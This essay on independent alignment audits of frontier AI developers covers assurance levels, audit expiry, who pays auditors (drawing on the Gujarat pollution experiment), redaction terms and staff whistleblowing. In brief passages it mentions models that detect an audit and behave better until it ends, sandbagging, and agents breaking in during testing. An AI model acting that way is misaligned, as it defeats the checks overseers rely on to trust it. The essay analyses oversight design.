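An AAL describes how auditors worked, and Brundage and colleagues do not give a detection rate for any level. Deep access does not guarantee a correct answer, since the team that wrongly concluded three clean models were sandbagging had the models' weights. Auditors can use the tools specific to AAL-4, such as cryptographic logs, to establish which models a company trained and ran, but not why a model behaves as it does. Even at AAL-3, the best available alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo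 Research or Transluce, so they have practical knowledge of audits but also an interest in more audits being done.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The idea of assurance levels comes partly from financial auditing, where accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing has come to light to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, requires much more testing of the underlying records. After that testing, the accountant can give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

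This wording also suits alignment audits. A clean result from a short alignment test resembles limited assurance, and readers should not read it as a positive opinion. When accountants cannot gather enough evidence for any opinion, they issue a disclaimer. Apollo did much the same when it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

The comparison with financial audits fails in other respects. An accountant checks accounts against detailed rules, and two accountants will mostly agree on what counts as an error. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no universally accepted audit criteria with enough detail. Without such criteria, an auditor who wrote that a model was aligned "in all material respects" would be using their own definition of the phrase. Brundage and colleagues also note that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

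Financial accounts cover a year that has ended, whereas developers keep changing a model and the systems around it. A model may also detect that it is being audited and behave better until the audit ends, a problem that financial auditors don't face even when a dishonest manager has falsified the accounts.

### When a result expires

Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer may give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Customers may also start using a chatbot to run software that wasn't connected to it during the audit. In each case, the audit transcripts accurately describe the system that was tested but not the one now in use.

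Further training is a reason to test a model again, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that even a tiny amount can matter. It proves that no black-box evaluation, even with unlimited access, can certify that a model will remain aligned after an update. This is because two networks can give identical answers to every input but have different weights, so the same training can change them differently.

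A toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* shows how. It returns its input unchanged whether *a* = *b* = 1 or *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, so no test of its answers can distinguish the two settings. If one training step then subtracts 0.1 × *b* from *a* and 0.1 × *a* from *b*, the network multiplies its input by 0.81 in the first case and by about −9 in the second. Developers do not usually build models this unstable, and the theorem does not estimate how often harmless training has such an effect. But it does mean that a model's certificate cannot be carried over to the next version based on the old version's answers alone.

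Small risks add up over repeated updates. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the probability of a fault rises from 4.5% after the clean audit to about 10% after six updates, the same as before the audit, even if nobody has found anything wrong.

A result can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from its models as very low. As The Next Web reports, Anthropic later raised that rating to low, though those models had not changed, because the report had not considered the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models.

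Auditors have begun to date and qualify their conclusions. METR states the assessment window near the top of its Frontier Risk Report. In May, it also promised to review Anthropic's February report again if the final public text changed enough to affect METR's opinion.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose live certification. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these changed materially. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in the model's everyday behaviour. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

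It is hard to decide which changes are material enough to require a new audit. There is no agreement, for example, on how large a gain in capability should trigger one. Even an AAL-1 audit takes weeks, so auditors could not keep up if every adjustment required a new audit. But if only major releases required one, a developer could alter a model a great deal in small steps. The developer also learns of each change before anyone else, so until auditors have their own monitoring, a certificate's validity depends on the company reporting its changes.

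## Who pays the auditor and how that affects findings

All the detection rates discussed so far rest on the assumption that auditors report the faults they find. But the developer usually chooses its auditor, pays it or controls what it can see, and decides whether to invite it back. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften a bad finding, or not to look very hard for one, even if it takes no fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor also has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it after an unfavourable report.

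AI audits are still too few and too varied to show how much who pays the auditor affects the findings. Auditors in older industries are paid in similar ways, and researchers have measured the effect in some of those industries.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment hired and paid a private firm to audit it. From the start, the regulator certified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

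*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that this worked badly. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 plants, with about half chosen at random for the new rules. It had four parts:

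- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

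Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and placed 73% of them just below it. Repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

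Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

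Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor even if the fee were fixed, and a reputation for leniency would still win business even if measurements were repeated. There is some separate evidence for pay for accuracy and for repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. More tentatively, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a repeat measurement.

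The effect on a reader's conclusions can be large. Based on the published averages, auditors reported roughly 35 of every 100 violations under the old rules and 86 under the new ones. Suppose an AI auditor's methods detect 60% of serious faults, but the auditor reports only 35% of those it detects. The auditor would then report only 21% of all serious faults. With the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, a clean report would lower the probability of a serious fault from 10% to 8.5%, compared with 4.5% if the auditor reported every fault it detected. This example is illustrative and does not estimate how honest AI auditors are.

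Two differences limit how far the experiment applies to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number, whereas two competent alignment auditors may honestly disagree. The closest equivalent to a repeat measurement would be to give auditors some models with planted faults and check whether they report the faults. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and it cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the study. A developer that volunteers for an audit may face no penalty for a bad result, so more honest reports might not change its conduct.

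### Credit ratings and Enron

The bias can occur without outright fraud. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The best-known case in accounting is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

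Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act set up a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. If a member of the audit team becomes one of the client's top executives, the audit firm cannot audit that company for a year. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out. Companies still pay their own auditors. Writing in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

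### Where AI auditors get their money

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies and gets its money from foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and the British government's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes its first large grant, of about $17 million. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and, in August 2026, announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. CNBC's two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years.

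METR accepts free access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that developers normally charge for by the token. It needs some of this support to test the models at all. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them more like a subsidy. It could help readers judge the subsidy by publishing what each developer's free tokens would have cost at normal prices.

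METR's donors have also drawn criticism. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. An earlier policy described by its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, appears to have been looser, excluding senior decision-makers and keeping such donations below half of METR's funding. METR's summary of the current ban does not mention investors. If ties to Anthropic did influence METR, they could make it too harsh on OpenAI as well as too gentle with Anthropic.

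Accenture's position is very different, because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company announced the arrangement and said in the same statement that this was not how it should work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, but that figure is not Accenture's fee.

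Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with AI developers. The researchers who called for "meaningfully independent" auditors in September wanted to exclude auditors that have significant other business with frontier AI companies, are owned or controlled by them, or receive any reward that depends on the findings. These minimum conditions would still allow a fixed fee.

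OpenAI pays some of its assessors with money or subsidised computing and does not tie payment to favourable results, according to a summary by Stan Ventures. This prevents payment for a good result, but an auditor that wants future contracts still has a financial reason to avoid a harsh report. Suppose an auditor hopes for four more contracts worth $500,000 each, and a harsh report would lower its chance of getting each one by 20 percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor $400,000 in expected income, even though no fee depends on the findings.

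Less is known about the other auditors. The UK government's AI Security Institute contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception, and Apollo has also done red-teaming for OpenAI and consulting for AI companies. It is not clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire for their embedded work, or who pays for SecureBio's review at Anthropic. Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and other organisations that would use their own funds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Auditors could settle the question by stating the fee, its source and any free computing in each report.

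### Dependence without a fee

METR charges no fee, but it carried out most of its listed model evaluations in partnership with the developer. It marks only three as having no company involvement, all of them evaluations of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

A developer can also use access as a reward without excluding anyone. OpenAI has given each of its four embedded assessors different terms, and Mother Jones criticises the company's power to do so. An auditor who sees a competitor get more time or better records may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the competitor was rewarded for milder reports. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the researchers who signed the September letter suggested as a remedy that developers admit several groups and give them all the same access as the developers' own safety staff.

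METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence that an auditor can criticise a company without losing access. In May METR publicly faulted the company's argument about automated research. Anthropic still let METR's staff work inside the company from August, and in October it made METR the only auditor in the top tier of its evaluator programme. In November METR reported that Anthropic's development had accelerated, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. That finding was awkward but perhaps not very damaging, since some investors may welcome news that a company is improving its product twice as fast. A recommendation that Anthropic withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test.

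### Shares, jobs and cooling-off periods

People who know enough to audit a leading developer have often worked for one. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these auditors may still own shares in their former employer, because staff usually have to wait before they can sell. An auditor with $2 million in such shares loses $20,000 if the price falls by 1%. The auditor could also gain from bad news about the former employer's competitors, so withdrawing only from audits of that employer may not be enough.

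Auditors also leave to work for developers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, even if the auditor's organisation refuses all payment. A cooling-off period reduces the temptation by delaying the move. It works less well for junior staff, who may be willing to wait, and it could discourage good people from becoming auditors.

The field is small. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A rule that barred every former employee of a developer from auditing for several years would therefore remove much of the available expertise. A narrower rule would bar people from auditing a recent employer but let them audit other developers once they had sold their shares. It could also require auditors to leave an audit as soon as they began discussing a job with the developer.

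Some auditors have written their own rules on conflicts of interest. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out some of its practices and recommends that the field model itself on older, larger industries. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having, but readers who learn that an auditor owns shares in the developer still can't tell how much the shares affected the report.

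### The case for paid, repeated work

There is a serious argument for letting auditors earn their living from this work and return to the same developer. Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models and built their safeguards, so METR has to compete with developers for staff who can follow those arguments. Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable money too unpredictable and too small to support a profession.

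Returning to the same company helps too. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a gap it had found in the company's argument months earlier. A new team would have spent some of that time learning which records existed and whom to ask.

This supports paying auditors well and engaging them for long periods, but not having the developer pay them. Gujarat's central pool paid almost twice what plants paid their own auditors. An AI fund could likewise hire a team to work at one developer for, say, three years, without renewal. The team would have time to learn the company's systems and could not lose a renewal by reporting problems. Some knowledge would be lost each time the team changed, but having the old and new teams overlap for a few months would preserve part of it.

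Rotating auditors is much less effective if the audited company still pays them. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation, which Britain requires for its listed companies. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant when they were reporting false readings. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at the next.

### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, $10 million would pay for at most ten audits at AAL-2.

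The industry would still be paying its own inspectors, only collectively, and could cut its contributions if the inspectors became too strict. A law that made the levy compulsory and fixed the formula in advance would largely prevent this. If the formula were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers would pay almost nothing, so a levy on total spending on computing would be fairer. The same law would also have to require access, because a fund can't make a developer open its records.

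A public body could go further and assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms doing much the same job, whereas the few AI auditors have different specialities, so a random draw could send biologists to investigate training incentives. The body could instead draw at random within each speciality. Where only one team was qualified, it could appoint that team for a fixed term and have others recheck a sample of its work. Developers could object to an auditor on security grounds, but the public body would decide.

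Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, favours having the government license auditors. He told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing helps to exclude incompetent auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat were certified too. If developers can choose and pay their licensed auditors, lenient ones will still attract business.

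Insurers would be a different kind of client because they lose money when an audit misses a fault that later causes a claim. They could commission audits themselves or, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, charge lower premiums to developers that pass credible ones. But insurance works best for many separate losses, such as car accidents, and Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the worst AI risks are global and systemic. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, however large the catastrophe, so it has too little reason to pay for preventing one that would bankrupt it. Koivula and Tlaie answer that clear liability laws would give developers a stronger reason to invest in rigorous audits. Insurers could still examine smaller losses, such as break-ins by agents during testing, and the weaknesses behind these might also contribute to larger losses.

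The German inspection associations known as TÜV began with a similar idea. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and its successors now certify everything from cars to medical devices. The founders had strong reasons to want honest inspections because a bad boiler could destroy its owner's factory, but the harm from a misaligned model might fall mostly on strangers. AI developers could recreate some of the original incentive by insuring one another. Each would have to help pay for damage caused by the others' models, and so would want those models inspected strictly. But competitors would also share in decisions about inspecting each developer's most secret work, which is a good reason to have an independent body run the association.

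## What the auditor may publish and what employees may say

Independent funding does the public little good if the auditor cannot publish what it finds. Developers have reasons for secrecy, because an auditor's notes may describe training methods that a competitor could copy or weaknesses that a criminal could exploit. But a company that can delete secrets from a report may also delete criticism, and outsiders can't easily tell which it has done.

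### From the auditor's notes to the public

A finding often begins as a note about an odd transcript, a chart or something an engineer said. The auditor checks it, puts it into a draft and sends the draft to the developer. The developer's staff correct mistakes and mark passages they want removed. The two sides argue about those passages, and the auditor publishes what remains.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI later redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

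The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. Readers can allow for a redaction if the auditor mentions it, but they cannot tell when the auditor has softened a sentence without being asked. An auditor could reduce this problem by giving its first full draft to a third party, who could later compare it with the published version.

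### Approval and redaction

Under an approval rule, the auditor can publish only what the developer agrees to, so the developer can block a report by not answering. Under a redaction rule, the auditor can publish everything except what the developer removes. The auditor may also have the right to say that the developer removed something and whether it mattered, a right that is valuable under either rule.

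In 2025, results from red-teaming an OpenAI model before its release fell under a confidentiality agreement or needed OpenAI's approval to be published. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards. It told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders who tested a released model on their own could publish freely.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that year shows how an auditor can keep readers informed under such restrictions. In a LessWrong comment, METR's Lucas Sato said the published report left out details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not check that claim, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

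In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything an auditor learns inside the company, the auditor needs the developer's approval to publish any of it.

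By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, and a week later the company announced its three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier still need approval to publish. The terms for three more extensive engagements are as follows:

| Engagement | What the developer can have removed | What the auditor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them to a significant extent |
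| METR as an embedded auditor at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether METR thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover |
| Apollo as an embedded auditor at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

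For METR's embedded work, Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The full list may be longer. Privilege could matter a good deal after an incident, because companies often have lawyers lead the investigation, but it normally protects communications with those lawyers, not the underlying facts.

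Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce than OpenAI's. A neutral reader can tell whether a passage contains customer data. Under OpenAI's rule, the reader would have to work out why the company wanted a passage removed, and almost any unfavourable finding from inside a company will rest on confidential information.

Delay can also make a report less useful, since the developer may have replaced the model by the time the report appears. METR proposed in October that developers allow timely publication, as Reuters reported. Security researchers commonly handle this by giving a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw, and then publishing whether or not the company is ready.

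The developers' worries about leaks are reasonable. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year in its list of updates. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's public systems, though METR believed that nobody had reached sensitive information. The companies discussed with evaluators a precaution that would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose an auditor able to compare them.

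### The redactions in METR's November report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before METR published the report on 5 November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version still included the main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

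uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, includes METR's summary of the redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It stated that the table, together with notes elsewhere in the report, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR printed a shorter summary instead, as Mowshowitz reports.

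METR distinguishes transparency about conclusions from transparency about evidence. It was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, so Anthropic could not suppress the finding that progress had accelerated. To be transparent about evidence, the report would have had to include enough material for readers to compare it with other sources and reach their own conclusions. METR acknowledged that the report did not do this, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

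In the report, METR published its benchmark calculation in some detail, so critics could point out that the result depended on debatable assumptions. They had a much harder time evaluating METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop progress within a year, because Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An independent check of that finding would have been especially useful because METR itself was unsure about it.

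Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to the report in a post that ETV Bharat reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is concerned about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

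The safety argument is persuasive for some of the material. If Anthropic has found a cheaper way to train models, a competitor could benefit just from learning which part of the process to work on. The argument is less persuasive for a figure that shows how much faster research has become but not why. The commercial argument is weaker in a report about catastrophic risk, and it came from a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that might help other AI developers, which fits both arguments, so readers cannot tell how much it withheld for safety and how much for profit.

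Anthropic could have labelled each redaction with its reason. American government agencies do this under the Freedom of Information Act, marking each deletion with the legal exemption they rely on. Anthropic could also have let a second auditor read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Neither step would have helped a competitor much. Mowshowitz supports a stronger remedy suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which is for Congress to subpoena the full report.

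McCandlish also stressed that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The redactions therefore do not show how Anthropic will treat METR's embedded work, where it has narrower rights to redact. Much of what METR examined for the November report, such as computing power and training efficiency, does not obviously belong to any of the categories that CNA names. If METR's first embedded report has similar redactions, either the full list of categories is much broader than those examples suggest or Anthropic is interpreting it too broadly.

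Counting redactions also understates how much a developer keeps secret, because the count misses anything the developer left out of the report in the first place. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But much of the report's evidence was unpublished, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

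### Staff interviews and attestation

Employees know whether a company follows the practices it has set out in its documents. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters were not running on contractors' chats, for example, someone who worked on the contractor platform might have been able to point this out long before it was disclosed in a risk report. Employees can also tell auditors which records to request and which official figures their colleagues don't trust.

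METR held about 15 interviews for its November assessment. Their scope was wide, but METR and Anthropic had agreed it beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR has called for private interviews, which would be difficult if the companies had their own employees observe embedded teams at work, another precaution they have discussed. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision in front of someone who may report back to that manager.

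Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says OpenAI's terms also bar it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can look for a gap in the system's logs and, if it finds one, report it using the logs as evidence, subject to redaction. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, readers may learn that Apollo could not settle a question about monitoring, but not what the engineer claimed.

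The rule is reasonable because an employee may misremember an event or repeat a rumour, and a false claim in an audit report could do real harm. But a request for attestation alerts OpenAI that somebody has talked. If only three people knew that the monitor was off, the company could easily guess who it was. Apollo can partly protect its sources by searching the records first and asking OpenAI to confirm several unrelated facts at once.

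### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three deny this was the real reason.

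Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. So by their account he did share material, and the dispute is over whether he was allowed to.

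CNBC reports that Balesni and Korbak both believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. But in his own post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed the true reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. He wrote that OpenAI gave him the reason about communication only verbally and without details, although talking to METR was his job.

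OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the employees described in their letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. Balesni had already challenged OpenAI to give the three any specific concerns in writing.

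The public evidence does not settle who is right. The employees' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in it. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little, but outsiders cannot check an accusation that it won't describe. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. That record includes an earlier dispute over what staff could say. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped terms that had made people choose between criticising the company and keeping shares they had already earned, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

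Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not end the relationship. One METR employee and one Redwood employee tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, and METR published the results on 22 October. In November, OpenAI made METR one of its four embedded assessors.

The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who do not know those grounds may decide it is safest to tell auditors nothing.

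Employees' fear of speaking could seriously weaken an audit. If five engineers know about a fault and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an auditor, the auditor has about a 97% chance of hearing of it. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 10%, the auditor's chance falls to about 41%. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently. After a well-publicised dismissal they may all stay silent, which would lower the auditor's chance further.

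In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Apollo's list of approved employees partly answers this for the people on it, but everyone else still has to judge how much they can safely say.

### Legal protection for staff and auditors

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report to the authorities or to their own managers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but does not list private auditors such as METR.

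The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar gap. It gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who tells METR about a badly designed alignment test would probably not qualify, since METR is a private organisation and a bad test may not be illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would give nationwide protection to reports of serious AI dangers, including reports to members of Congress. Lawmakers could fill the gap by also protecting employees who report to recognised auditors, if the auditors keep trade secrets confidential.

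Auditors need protection too. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue them or close their accounts, provided the testers followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws. This would help an academic who tests a public chatbot more than an embedded auditor, who has signed a confidentiality agreement and may, for example, find evidence of an urgent danger in a passage that the developer insists on redacting. A safe harbour for that case would let the auditor show the passage to a named public authority without being liable for breach of contract.

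More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the September letter on auditor independence, which includes a demand for protection from retaliation. Auditors may have more reason to fear losing access than being sued. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Immunity from lawsuits would not stop a developer from withdrawing access, so an auditor who means to publish bad news also needs a fixed term of access that the developer cannot cut short.

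## How developers and their boards use audit results

An auditor's findings usually reach the developer's safety staff first. The company's safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, mostly determines whether the findings go further and whether anyone has to act on them. The law also requires directors to pay attention to serious warnings, though it leaves them largely free to decide how to respond.

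### Who receives a result and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed in July along with the other two.

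| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review required | If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review | Not as a fixed condition of release | Not as a fixed condition of release |
| Outside review optional | Comments on other risk reports | Tests of a model or its safeguards, if OpenAI decides that a release warrants them | Tests by outside evaluators |
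| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils, which approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, whose safety committee can delay a release | Unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Duty to answer an auditor in writing | None | None | None |

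At Anthropic, the staff who draft a risk report collect criticism from colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, and need approval from both only if their case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

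A formal outside review also comes late. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. The delay was longer in 2026. Anthropic relied on its August risk report when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but METR did not review the report's section on misalignment until October. The pre-release test that METR summarised on 22 September had not covered alignment.

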